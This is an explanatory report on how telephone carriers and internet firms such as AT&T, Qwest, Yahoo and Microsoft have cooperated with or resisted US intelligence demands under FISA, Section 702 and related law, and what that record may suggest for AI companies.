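# How technology companies have answered intelligence agencies, and what their record suggests about AI companies

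## How intelligence agencies seek companies' help, and how the answers become known

Intelligence agencies learn much of what they know through private companies. Telephone carriers run the cables, cloud and email firms store the messages, and device makers write the software that protects them, so an agency that wants to read someone's communications usually needs one of these firms to help. During the Second World War, the American telegraph company Western Union gave US intelligence copies of all international cables. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, recounts that the company continued for thirty years after the war, without any legal basis, until a Senate committee exposed the practice in 1976. Other firms have gone to court over access to a single email account. AI developers now receive requests too, and the record of these older cases is the main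 guide to how they might answer.

Agencies seek several kinds of help from companies. Most often they want stored data, such as the emails, photos and account records on a company's servers. They may also want live access to traffic as it passes through a cable. They may want a change to a product, as the FBI did in 2016 when it sought Apple's help to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Sometimes they want to buy a tool, such as a database or an AI model. Whatever the request, they often want the company to keep quiet about it. Ian Samuel (2018), in *The New Writs of Assistance*, argued that a government able to secure this kind of help gains "the ability to learn almost anything about anyone".

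A compelled request has legal force behind it, such as a warrant, a court order or a directive. Voluntary assistance is help that no law requires, including anything a company does beyond what an order demands. A company under an order can comply at once, read the order as narrowly as its words allow, ask a court to set it aside, or refuse and take the consequences. A company under no order can agree to help or decline. A company's default stance is the choice it usually makes among these options.

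A case from January 2006 shows how differently companies can respond to nearly identical requests. The US Justice Department, defending a child-protection law in court, subpoenaed search data from several internet companies. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied without objection. Google refused, went to court, and eventually handed over only part of what the government requested.

### The legal instruments

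Agencies compel companies to help mostly under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, which created a secret court to hear the government's applications. For an ordinary surveillance order, officials need the Attorney General's approval and then a judge's. The judge hears only from the government and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the line or account to be monitored. The company that must carry out the order can object only after receiving it, and for these orders the act provides no petition procedure like the one Congress later wrote for Section 702. Other parts of the act cover physical searches, devices that log who contacts whom, and certain business records.

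Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what is collected. The court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the US agencies, put the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier. Messages that Americans send to a target also end up in the agencies' databases.

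The government sends its Section 702 directives to "electronic communication service providers". A provider can formally challenge a directive before the secret court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government can also ask the court to compel compliance, and a provider that disobeys the resulting order risks contempt.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, widened the definition of a provider. The older definition covered telephone carriers, email and messaging services, companies that store or process data for customers, and others with access to communications. The act added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Congress added this language after the court ruled that one unnamed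 company fell outside the old definition. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, and the Justice Department promised to use the new language only for the type of company in that case. Critics, chief among them Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, warned that the text could cover almost anyone with access to a server or router. The critics have the stronger argument, because a later administration need not keep the promise and a court would apply the text. A bill in the current Congress would narrow the definition again.

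Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Congress had passed a six-week extension in April, but Democrats turned against a longer one after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, as CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection has continued because the secret court issued a one-year approval in March, and the transition rules keep existing directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that they will expire on March 17, 2027, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

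The Congressional Research Service's reading gives companies little legal basis for using the lapse to stop cooperating. Directives remain binding, and companies that obey them keep their legal immunity. The court also held in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law had expired, that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry. However, Defense One (2026) reported that the lapse could leave technology providers in legal uncertainty, and some commentators expected companies to be reluctant to cooperate.

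In November the heads of the agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Baratta (2026) described in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden and other opponents want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. Congress had not reached a decision by early December. If it doesn't pass a law before March, the government will generally need a separate order, with probable cause, for each target, and officials seem unlikely to manage that for anything like 350,000 people.

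A senior FBI official can sign a national security letter without a judge's approval. The FBI can use it to obtain only limited customer records, such as a subscriber's name, address, length of service and call records, and not the content of messages. The recipient can ask a court to set the letter aside. It can also object to the ban on disclosure that usually comes with the letter. Since 2015 it has only had to notify the government of its objection, and the government must then go to a judge and justify the ban.

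Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs collection that falls outside FISA, mostly abroad. No court approves this collection; the agencies follow procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order gives them no power to compel a company, so a firm either helps voluntarily or does not know about the collection, and it has no demand to contest in either case. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was copying traffic from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad without the companies' knowledge. Presidential orders may matter more if Section 702 remains lapsed. In June 2026 two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, to fill the gap.

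Most of these instruments come with gag orders. FISA orders and Section 702 directives require the company to keep them secret, and in criminal cases a judge can forbid a company from telling a customer about a warrant. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, described agencies as routinely using such orders on companies like Verizon and Google. A company can challenge a gag order in court, but until it wins, it cannot tell the people whose data it has handed over.

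### One request inside a company

The law sets out who may ask for a company's help but gives little idea of what happens once the company receives the request. The best account of that comes from research on criminal warrants. Yan Fang's *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* (2024) draws on interviews with twenty company staff and twenty-seven investigators and prosecutors, conducted between 2019 and 2023.

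At many companies, a detective who wants the contents of a suspect's account starts at a web portal, where she enters her badge number and agency, uploads the warrant and perhaps ticks data types on a menu. The request goes to a reviewer, who is usually not a lawyer and generally sees the warrant but not the affidavit, the police's sworn statement of the facts of the case. Fang calls this "knowledge misalignment", because the detective has a poor idea of what data the company stores and the reviewer, who does know that, has a poor idea of the case.

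The reviewer first has to work out which of the company's records match the warrant's terms. A warrant may ask for a "buddy list" at a company that keeps nothing by that name, or keeps two things that might fit. A lawyer at a rental platform told Fang that when warrants demanded "session times", a statutory phrase that refers to logging in and out, he took it to mean when the user had rented something and for how long. If the request looks too broad, the reviewer may call the detective, or pass it to a superior who asks whether it rests on enough evidence. Some investigators resented this second review after a judge had already signed the warrant.

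Staff then narrow the request. When asked for "all records", they often send data from only the one or two products the company is best known for, and they may shorten the range of dates. At larger firms, staff get the data from an in-house query tool, which engineers built by guessing what police tend to need. One director said, "you click the button in the tool, it spits out a file". His staff might leave such a tool unchanged for a year or two, and would send its standard output even when a warrant required something different.

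The file goes to the detective, who seldom comes back with questions. One detective did ask about photos missing from the file, because he had the suspect's phone and could see them backing up to the company's cloud. The company's lawyer replied that if the photos were there, the team would have produced them. Few investigators go to court over such gaps, because a local prosecutor with violent crimes to prosecute cannot spare a month to fight a giant company.

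Fang concludes that staff mainly try to get through the work, and that helping or resisting the government is secondary. It is uncertain how far this applies to intelligence requests. Her interviewees dealt with criminal warrants, most of the company staff worked for large firms, and none came from a telephone company or internet provider. A Section 702 directive also sets up a continuing relationship rather than a single handover. Still, someone has to turn an intelligence demand into a database query too, and a tool that an engineer wrote years earlier may determine much of how the company responds.

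### Rozenshtein's theory of resistance

The best-known theory of company behaviour, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats it as a deliberate choice. He calls firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook "surveillance intermediaries" because they stand between the state and people's data and can make surveillance easier or harder. He argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist. The financial reasons grew after 2013, when revelations about surveillance drove foreign customers away from American firms and privacy became a selling point. The ideological reasons come from the people who run these firms, some of whom think the government collects too much data.

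Rozenshtein groups companies' methods of resisting surveillance under three headings. The first is insistence on procedure, backed by lawsuits. The company stops helping informally, demands the correct legal order, hands over the minimum and goes to court when it thinks an order goes too far. It sometimes loses, as Facebook did in 2017 when it challenged warrants in a Manhattan disability-fraud case. The second is what he calls technological unilateralism. A company designs a product so that it cannot comply, for instance by using end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys. It needs no permission from a court or legislature to do this, and even a valid warrant will then yield nothing readable. The third is politics, meaning lobbying and public campaigns against surveillance.

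On this account, the firms also draw other parts of the government into disputes over surveillance. A lawsuit makes a judge rule on a practice that might otherwise have continued quietly, and a public campaign can get Congress involved. Departments responsible for trade or diplomacy have a reason to object when surveillance hurts American business abroad. Rozenshtein thinks firms strengthen democratic control when they force a public debate, but weaken it when their engineering blocks powers that the law has given the government. He also warns that companies have "idiosyncratic ideological views on surveillance" and may win trust they do not deserve.

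*Cooperation or Resistance?* raises one serious objection, that firms differ from one another and change over time. AT&T eagerly helped the NSA after the attacks of September 2001. Western Union returned to informal cooperation in the same period, decades after its cable programme had ended in scandal. Fang raises a second serious objection, arguing that scholars have studied the publicised fights and assumed that everyday practice reflects the same attitude. Facebook received 19,393 search warrants from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017, and no company deliberates over every request at that volume.

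Rozenshtein's theory seems best read as an account of how large consumer technology firms behaved after 2013 in disputes that reached their senior lawyers. It explains a lot about those disputes, but it was never likely to explain how a telephone company behaved in 2001.

### Leaks, lawsuits and transparency reports

Most of the evidence about companies' choices comes from leaks, litigation and the companies' own reports, none of which gives a fair sample.

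The largest leak began in June 2013, when journalists started publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One was a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Others described PRISM, a programme under which the NSA used Section 702 to obtain data from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. A slide referred to collection "directly from the servers", and some early reports took this to mean that the firms had willingly opened their systems, which the companies denied. Official accounts later described a narrower process, in which the government sends a provider identifiers such as email addresses and the provider must return the matching communications. *Cooperation or Resistance?* found no evidence that Google or Facebook had willingly given direct access.

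That slide illustrates the limits of leaks in general. Leaks can expose cooperation that nobody would have admitted to, but officials wrote the documents in shorthand for colleagues and left out whatever a company's lawyers had argued before giving in. The documents also cover only what the leaker could access before leaving.

Court papers are detailed, and both sides have to be careful about facts, but when a company complies, there is no case. In the 2006 subpoena dispute, the Justice Department mentioned in its reply to Google that the other companies had complied, so their cooperation became public because Google refused. Even when a company does fight, the case can stay hidden for years if it is in the secret surveillance court.

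Transparency reports are a partial remedy, since companies publish them regularly whether or not they have had a dispute. They are fairly informative about ordinary police requests. In early 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each produced at least some information for about eighty percent of requests. But that figure doesn't show how much they disclosed, because a demand for everything counts the same whether a reviewer narrows it to a login history or sends the whole mailbox.

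The figures for national security requests are much less precise. Under a 2015 law, companies that want to publish them must choose among set formats, with ranges of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100, and the two narrowest ranges require them to combine all national security requests into one total. A firm that reports "0 to 499" FISA orders for content in two successive half-years may have received none in either period, or 3 in the first and 480 in the second. A separate line for the accounts affected, also in ranges, can be more informative, because a single directive may cover many targets. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

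In the two wider formats, FISA figures must also be at least six months old, and a company must wait 540 days before counting the first order it receives concerning a new product or service. This matters for AI companies, whose products are mostly new. The counts need not include voluntary assistance, commercial sales or anything collected without the company's knowledge. The government publishes its own total of Section 702 targets but does not break it down by company.

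Resistance is therefore much easier to see than cooperation. A company that fights in open court creates a public record and often gains some credit with its customers, while one that cooperates in secret is usually forbidden to disclose it and would have little reason to if it could. Western Union's arrangement stayed hidden for three decades. Some resistance is secret too, so the public record also misses some of that. But when a company has fought several public battles and has no known case of secret cooperation, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence of how it behaves than the battles are, particularly if the company is only a few years old.

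## Telephone companies and the National Security Agency: opposite answers after 2001

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect calls, emails and phone records inside the United States without orders from the FISA court. The agency needed help from the carriers that owned the cables and switches, and it told them taking part was voluntary. In a 2009 working draft that Snowden later leaked, the NSA's inspector general described how the agency approached seven companies and what each replied.

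The inspector general identified the companies only by letter. Companies A and B contacted the NSA before the president signed the order, asking "what can we do to help?" Staff at Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calls around September 11 and offered the records, which the NSA had no authority to accept. After the president signed the order, Companies A, B and C agreed to cooperate within days. Company D, an internet provider, gave minimal help. Company E negotiated into 2003 before its general counsel declined. Company F, also an internet provider, stayed out because it feared liability. The NSA gave up on Company G when the company's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer.

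Company A was almost certainly AT&T, and Company B was probably MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006. The inspector general reported that Company A had access to 39 percent of international calls and Company B to 28 percent, and ProPublica's *A Trail of Evidence Leading to AT&T's Partnership with the NSA* matched those figures to the carriers' market shares in a 1999 federal report. Company E is thought to be Qwest, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Rocky Anderson threatens suit over alleged spying during 2002 Olympics* (2019).

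### AT&T and FAIRVIEW

AT&T was cooperating with the NSA long before 2001. In 1985, a year after the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly, the NSA started a programme called FAIRVIEW with AT&T as its only partner. *The New York Times* and ProPublica described the programme in a joint investigation in August 2015, using Snowden's documents from 2003 to 2013. Scientific American reprinted the investigation as *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*.

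In 2011 the NSA spent $188.9 million on FAIRVIEW, about twice what it spent on its next-largest corporate programme, STORMBREW, which included Verizon and MCI. AT&T's share of the FAIRVIEW money is unknown. The company installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs, far more than Verizon did, and its engineers were the first to try out new NSA technology. In September 2003 AT&T became the first partner to turn on a new system for collecting internet traffic, and it was soon forwarding more than a million emails a day for the agency to search by keyword. The NSA reminded officials visiting AT&T to be polite, because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship".

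The documents never name AT&T, so the reporters had to work out which company was the partner. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan had cut a FAIRVIEW cable, and the NSA noted that collection resumed on August 5. Only one of the damaged cables came back into service that day, and AT&T operated its American end. An NSA glossary also used a term for internet hubs that was specific to AT&T. Several former intelligence officials confirmed that the partner was AT&T, and there is little reason to doubt it.

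AT&T did much of the NSA's filtering itself. An email crosses the internet as many small packets, which can take different routes and travel among other people's packets, so equipment has to copy and search a great deal of unrelated traffic to find one message. ProPublica's *Here's Why the Close Collaboration Between the NSA and AT&T Matters* explains that AT&T filtered the traffic on the agency's instructions and forwarded the results. The NSA usually had no direct access to AT&T's hubs, and new instructions sometimes took a while to take effect. Carriers also pass traffic to one another under peering arrangements, so the equipment could search emails of people who had never been AT&T customers.

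### Which help had a legal order behind it

Some of AT&T's help was compelled. In 2012 the company helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to tap the internet line that AT&T ran under contract at the United Nations headquarters in New York. From 2011 it gave the agency 1.1 billion domestic mobile-phone records a day under the business-records section of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks.

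The help that began in October 2001 rested on the president's authority alone. The NSA sent 147 letters asking companies for assistance, 44 of them to Company A. In the early letters, it stated that the president had authorised the request and that the Attorney General agreed. The government brought the programme under court orders in stages: internet metadata (who contacted whom, and when) in July 2004, phone records in May 2006, and the content of calls and emails in January 2007.

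Domestic wiretapping law does not cover emails between foreigners that cross American cables, so companies could hand them over without a court order. Intelligence officials told the reporters that companies did so voluntarily. By 2013 FAIRVIEW was processing 60 million of these emails a day. AT&T had provided their contents for years before Verizon began to do so in March 2013.

AT&T also helped the FBI without valid legal requests. The bureau's general counsel told Congress that between 2003 and 2006 AT&T gave agents "sneak peeks" at the calling records of communities of hundreds of people. Verizon told Congress that it had not provided similar information. This is the clearest case in which AT&T went further than a competitor.

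AT&T declined to discuss the 2015 findings. Its spokesman, Brad Burns, said the company gave investigators nothing voluntarily unless "a person's life is in danger and time is of the essence". Costa-Roberts (2015), in *AT&T cooperated extensively with NSA, Snowden documents reveal*, reported that AT&T had told the US securities regulator in 2013 that it complied with requests "only to the extent required by law". Burns used the present tense, and AT&T may have changed its practice after Snowden, but his statement can't be true of 2001 to 2006, when the NSA itself regarded the help as voluntary.

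### Qwest's refusal

Qwest ran about 14.5 million local phone lines in 14 mostly western states. In May 2006, after the press reported that the largest carriers were giving the NSA their customers' call records, a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, explained why Qwest had refused. According to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*, Nacchio learned that the government had no warrant and did not want to use any legal process, including the secret court. He concluded that the request violated the Telecommunications Act and told his staff to refuse it. Other people familiar with the talks said that Qwest's lawyers had proposed seeking the secret court's approval, and that the NSA refused because the court might not agree.

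The inspector general gave a less flattering account. In early 2002 the NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The chief executive agreed on February 11, and eight days later the company sent a written proposal for copying its records regularly. Its general counsel later decided against helping. Nacchio was Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, so if Company E was Qwest, he agreed to at least one NSA request.

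In 2013 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Qwest had done more, helping the FBI and the NSA monitor all emails and texts in the Salt Lake City area around the time of the 2002 Winter Olympics. The national security blog emptywheel compared these versions in *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* and could not reconcile them. Michael Hayden, who led the NSA during the Games, denied in a 2017 court declaration that it had carried out indiscriminate surveillance there. Thomas Drake, a former senior NSA executive, contradicted him, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *NSA conducted blanket surveillance of Salt Lakers during 2002 Games* (2017).

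All the accounts are consistent with Qwest having refused to supply call records on a permanent basis. It is unclear whether the company helped for a few weeks in 2002, and its general counsel seems to deserve at least as much credit for the refusal as Nacchio.

### The claim of retaliation

Nacchio made a second claim in court papers that became public in October 2007. He and James Payne, who handled Qwest's government business, met the NSA on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the attacks. They expected to discuss Groundbreaker, a large contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. Nacchio said that the NSA also made a request, that he refused it, and that the agency then punished Qwest by denying it Groundbreaker and perhaps other work. The government blacked out the request, but ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) took it to be for customers' calling records.

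By then Nacchio had strong reasons to make such a claim. In April 2007 a jury had convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling shares in the spring of 2001, when he knew that Qwest's revenue was in trouble. The court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2009). He had wanted to tell the jury that he was optimistic about Qwest because he expected secret government contracts, but the trial judge excluded the classified evidence.

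The appeals court agreed with the judge on that point. The Tenth Circuit (2008) reasoned in its March opinion that an executive with confidential information must either disclose it or stop trading. Even if the evidence proved everything Nacchio said, secret good news could not excuse him for trading on secret bad news. Two of the three judges nevertheless voted to overturn the conviction because the trial judge had excluded an expert witness. The full court then restored the conviction by five votes to four, as the ABA Journal reported in *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*.

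These rulings left open whether the NSA had retaliated, because that made no difference to the charges. Other court papers, which prosecutors used to rebut Nacchio, showed that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won Groundbreaker in July 2001 (Henson 2007, *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*). But emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* pointed out that the government had not disputed that the NSA asked Qwest for something the company's general counsel thought illegal.

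Qwest's place among the suppliers makes a complete ban unlikely, though it might have won more work if it had agreed. The evidence that the NSA threatened Qwest is better. The 2006 press reports, which relied on anonymous sources, said the agency had warned Qwest that refusing could hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. Nobody has shown that the agency carried out the threat. Anthropic made a similar complaint against the Pentagon in 2026, and much more of that dispute was public.

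### *Hepting* and the 2008 immunity

AT&T faced a different danger, a lawsuit from its own customers. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed the class action *Hepting v. AT&T* on their behalf. The main witness was Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who said that in 2003 he had seen a secret room in the company's San Francisco building where the NSA had installed equipment.

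Federal law already protected a carrier that acted on a court order or on the Attorney General's written certification that none was needed. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2006), AT&T argued that the customers suing it had to show it had received no certification. According to the inspector general, the Attorney General sent certifications under that provision to Companies A, B and C on January 24, 2006, more than four years after the programme began and a month after *The New York Times* exposed it.

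The government joined the case and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss it to protect state secrets. He refused because the president and other officials had already discussed the surveillance so openly that he did not think the lawsuit itself would endanger national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies State Secrets Claim*. He also rejected AT&T's claim to immunity, finding that no "reasonable entity in its position could have believed" the alleged dragnet was legal, CBS News reported. He was assuming the customers' allegations were true, and no trial ever tested them.

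In July 2008, while AT&T and the government were appealing, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which also created Section 702. The act required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the Attorney General certified that one of several conditions held. One condition was that the company had given no help, and another was that it had helped with the president's programme between September 2001 and January 2007 under a written request stating that the activity was authorised and lawful. The NSA's letters had given this assurance. The Attorney General filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases on June 3, 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*.

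The act left customers free to sue the government, and the Senate Intelligence Committee had recommended only "narrowly circumscribed" immunity for the companies, as emptywheel's *Vaughn Walker Dismisses Challenge to Retroactive Immunity* (2009) noted. The suits against the government did badly. In 2015 a judge dismissed most of *Jewel v. NSA*, which also relied on Klein's evidence, without deciding whether the surveillance was constitutional.

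Immunity greatly reduced the legal liability of the carriers that had said yes. Federal law allows damages of $1,000 or more for each customer whose records a carrier unlawfully discloses, so a class of ten million customers could have claimed $10 billion. AT&T paid no damages in *Hepting*. Company F had turned the NSA down because of a risk that Congress later removed for the companies that took it. A general counsel who receives an informal request today knows this history and might expect Congress to help again. That would be a gamble, because the protection for the president's programme covered a fixed period that had already ended when Congress acted.

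The act also protects companies that obey Section 702 directives, which probably matters more in the long run. A company that wants to help can now ask for a directive and face little legal risk. One carrier had tried this approach before the act. After the press exposed the programme in December 2005, the carrier told the NSA that it would prefer a court to compel it to hand over phone records. In May 2006 the government obtained an order that gave the agency essentially the same access as before. The order made the help compulsory, but the company had asked for it, so a court order doesn't show that a company was reluctant.

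### Orders that no carrier contested

The secret court renewed the phone-records orders about every 90 days. In August 2013, two months after Snowden's documents revealed the orders, Claire Eagan, one of the court's judges, wrote that no company receiving one had ever challenged its legality, although the law allowed companies to do so. By then, carriers had obeyed the orders for seven years. Yahoo, by contrast, had fought a different kind of surveillance demand in the same court in 2007 and 2008.

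In December 2013, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the programme was probably unconstitutional. Verizon challenged its order the next month, asking the secret court whether it was still valid, and the court upheld it in March 2014. Verizon's resistance was cautious, since it came only after the programme was public and a judge had ruled against it.

The carriers would have had a respectable legal case if they had challenged the bulk collection of phone records earlier. In May 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, won a federal appeals court ruling that the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection. Congress ended the programme the following month.

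### Why carriers usually agreed

Telephone companies depend on the government in ways that most internet firms do not. They need federal licences, including one for every undersea cable they bring ashore. Verizon applied for a licence to land a trans-Pacific cable in February 2007, and ProPublica found that the NSA began work on a collection site for the same cable that month. There is no evidence that regulators made the licence conditional on cooperation, but a carrier that needs such licences has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

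The government is also a large customer. In 1985, the year FAIRVIEW began, AT&T won its first big contract as an independent company, a nearly $1 billion deal to supply the NSA with computers and services.

Carriers also have less freedom to design systems that prevent surveillance. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires them to build networks on which they can carry out wiretap orders. Rozenshtein describes some technology firms engineering their systems so that they are unable to comply, but a phone company can't do this with its ordinary telephone service.

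The companies also differed in whether they had staff cleared to work with the NSA. The agency has had secret relationships with American companies since the Second World War, and by 2009 it had more than 100. Companies A and B employed groups of staff with top-secret clearances who bundled call records into large files and sent them to the agency every hour or every day. When the NSA wanted help in October 2001, it sent staff who already managed these relationships to see cleared officials at Companies A, B and C. Company D had nobody with the clearance even to store the NSA's request letters.

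Qwest shared most of these features, including licences, classified contracts and obligations under the 1994 law. Such pressures may explain why carriers usually agreed, but not why Qwest declined. The inspector general's account suggests that company lawyers played a role. Lawyers or liability concerns impeded cooperation at Companies E, F and G, and even Company C's general counsel asked in 2003 for a written opinion and a directive to comply. Seven companies are too few to prove much, and the firms whose lawyers objected were mostly those that already had weaker ties to the NSA. Still, the NSA got its quickest agreements from officials whose jobs already involved working with it.

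European carriers have sometimes had even less choice. In June 2014 Vodafone, the British mobile company, published a report on government demands in 29 countries. In a small number of them, which it did not name, the law gave agencies a direct connection to its network. Vodafone received no individual requests there, so it had nothing to refuse, and it did not know how many people the agencies were monitoring. AT&T could at least have objected, because it received the NSA's instructions and ran the filters itself. Press reports based on Snowden's documents had also listed Vodafone's cable business among the firms helping GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the company's openness does not prove that it resisted.

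## Yahoo and Microsoft: how two companies' conduct changed

Email and cloud companies need fewer government licences than telephone carriers, and many of their customers live abroad, so they have more freedom and more reason to object. Yahoo and Microsoft used that freedom at different times. Yahoo fought the government in the secret surveillance court in 2007 and 2008, but in 2015 it searched all its customers' incoming mail for the government without challenging the demand in court. Microsoft handed over search data without objection in 2006, and in 2012 it worked with the FBI to keep a new email service accessible to the NSA, but from 2013 it sued the government repeatedly.

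### Yahoo's secret court case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. The law let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct a company to help monitor people reasonably believed to be abroad, including Americans, without a warrant for each target. Government lawyers discussed the law with Yahoo before sending any directives and came away expecting the company to refuse, according to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014). Olsen, a Justice Department official, swore the declaration in May 2008, and the government released it six years later.

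The directives arrived on November 8, 2007, and Yahoo's outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, refused them in a letter the same day. He argued that the surveillance could violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, because it could catch Americans travelling abroad or writing to someone there. He also thought the court's role was too small. It could review only part of the government's paperwork and correct only clear errors, and it had months to do so, while Yahoo had to comply immediately. The law also required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, but Zwillinger thought the Constitution might require it to be the main one.

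Zwillinger's last objection was the financial risk of lawsuits. The act protected companies from them, but it was due to expire in February 2008, and a directive, which could run for a year, might outlast it. AT&T and other carriers were facing dozens of suits over their help to the NSA, and Zwillinger wrote that obeying without a court order carried "an unacceptable level of liability risk". An order would bring immunity, so losing in court would have settled this objection. But Yahoo kept fighting after it had an order, which suggests that it meant its constitutional objections too.

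Instead of suing, Yahoo waited for the government to ask the court to compel it, which the government did on November 21. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the government on April 25, 2008, in a 98-page opinion. Zwillinger first read a redacted copy at the Justice Department, under instructions not to take notes on the page about what Yahoo would have to do. Yahoo appealed, and told the government on May 6 that it would not start the surveillance until the court decided whether to suspend the order during the appeal.

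The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), filed three days later, proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fine would apply only if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still did not comply within another 24 hours. The court refused the same day, and Yahoo began to comply under the threat of contempt. If Yahoo had not complied, the fines would have passed $7 billion in twelve weeks. Its revenue for 2008 was $7.2 billion, according to the NZ Herald. The Justice Department later defended the request by pointing out that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and still refused to comply.

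### The ruling in *In re Directives*

The appeal court ruled against Yahoo on August 22, 2008. Selya (2008), writing for the three judges in *In re Directives*, did accept that Yahoo could argue on its customers' behalf. People normally cannot go to court over someone else's rights, but the act let a company challenge a directive's legality and did not limit the grounds.

The judges then considered whether the government needed warrants. The Supreme Court had excused them in "special needs" cases, where the government's purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would get in the way. It had upheld drug tests for school athletes and railway workers on this reasoning. Selya extended it to surveillance aimed at foreign powers and their agents abroad, because waiting for a warrant could make the agencies miss time-sensitive information. He also refused to require that gathering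 intelligence be the main purpose of the surveillance, since terrorism investigations are usually criminal matters too.

A search without a warrant must still be reasonable, so the judges weighed national security against the safeguards in place. Before the government could monitor an American abroad, the Attorney General had to find probable cause that the person was an agent of a foreign power, and the surveillance could last no more than 90 days. Other rules limited what the agencies could keep about Americans who were not targets. The judges found these safeguards sufficient and dismissed the fear of abuse as "little more than a lament" about officials acting in bad faith.

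The ruling has two weak points. First, the judges relied partly on classified procedures that the government had shown to them but not to Yahoo. They then faulted Yahoo because it had "presented no evidence of any actual harm", though it could not easily find flaws in procedures it had not read. Second, the judges accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of messages it had collected incidentally from Americans. That assurance is hard to reconcile with Section 702 today, since the agencies keep Americans' messages to foreign targets and can search for them.

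The court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that showed a company had fought the government but left out Yahoo's name. Press reports named Yahoo in June 2013. On September 11, 2014, the government released the briefs and more of the opinion. The *Statement by the ODNI and the U.S. DOJ on the Declassification* (2014) argued that the FISA Amendments Act protected Americans better than the law it had replaced, the Protect America Act, which the court had upheld. For example, the newer act required a judge rather than the Attorney General to approve the targeting of an American abroad. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel, said "we had to fight every step of the way", DW reported.

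Yahoo's defeat also made resistance harder for other companies. With the court's permission, the government showed other technology firms documents from the case to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Lawyers at those firms would have learned that the constitutional argument had failed and what it might cost to keep making it.

### The 2015 email scanning

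In the spring of 2015 Yahoo searched every incoming email for a set of characters the government had supplied and stored copies of the matches for agents to collect. Reuters reported this on October 4, 2016, in *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users*, citing two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. They said that the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives had decided to obey, partly because they expected to lose in court. Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had the company's email engineers write the program and did not involve its security team.

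The security team discovered the program in May, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When Alex Stamos, the head of security, learned that Mayer had authorised it, he resigned. He told his staff that the decision had hurt users' security, because a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. He moved to Facebook in June and did not publicly mention any problem at Yahoo.

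A day after the Reuters story, a government official gave a milder version in The New York Times' *Yahoo Said to Have Aided U.S. Email Surveillance by Adapting Spam Filter* (2016). Investigators knew that agents of a state-sponsored terrorist group were using Yahoo's email. They didn't know which accounts, but they knew the messages carried a "highly unique" digital signature. A judge of the secret court found probable cause to believe that only a foreign power used the signature, and ordered Yahoo to look for it. Yahoo adapted the system that already scanned mail for spam, malware and images of child abuse, and the FBI received copies of the matching messages.

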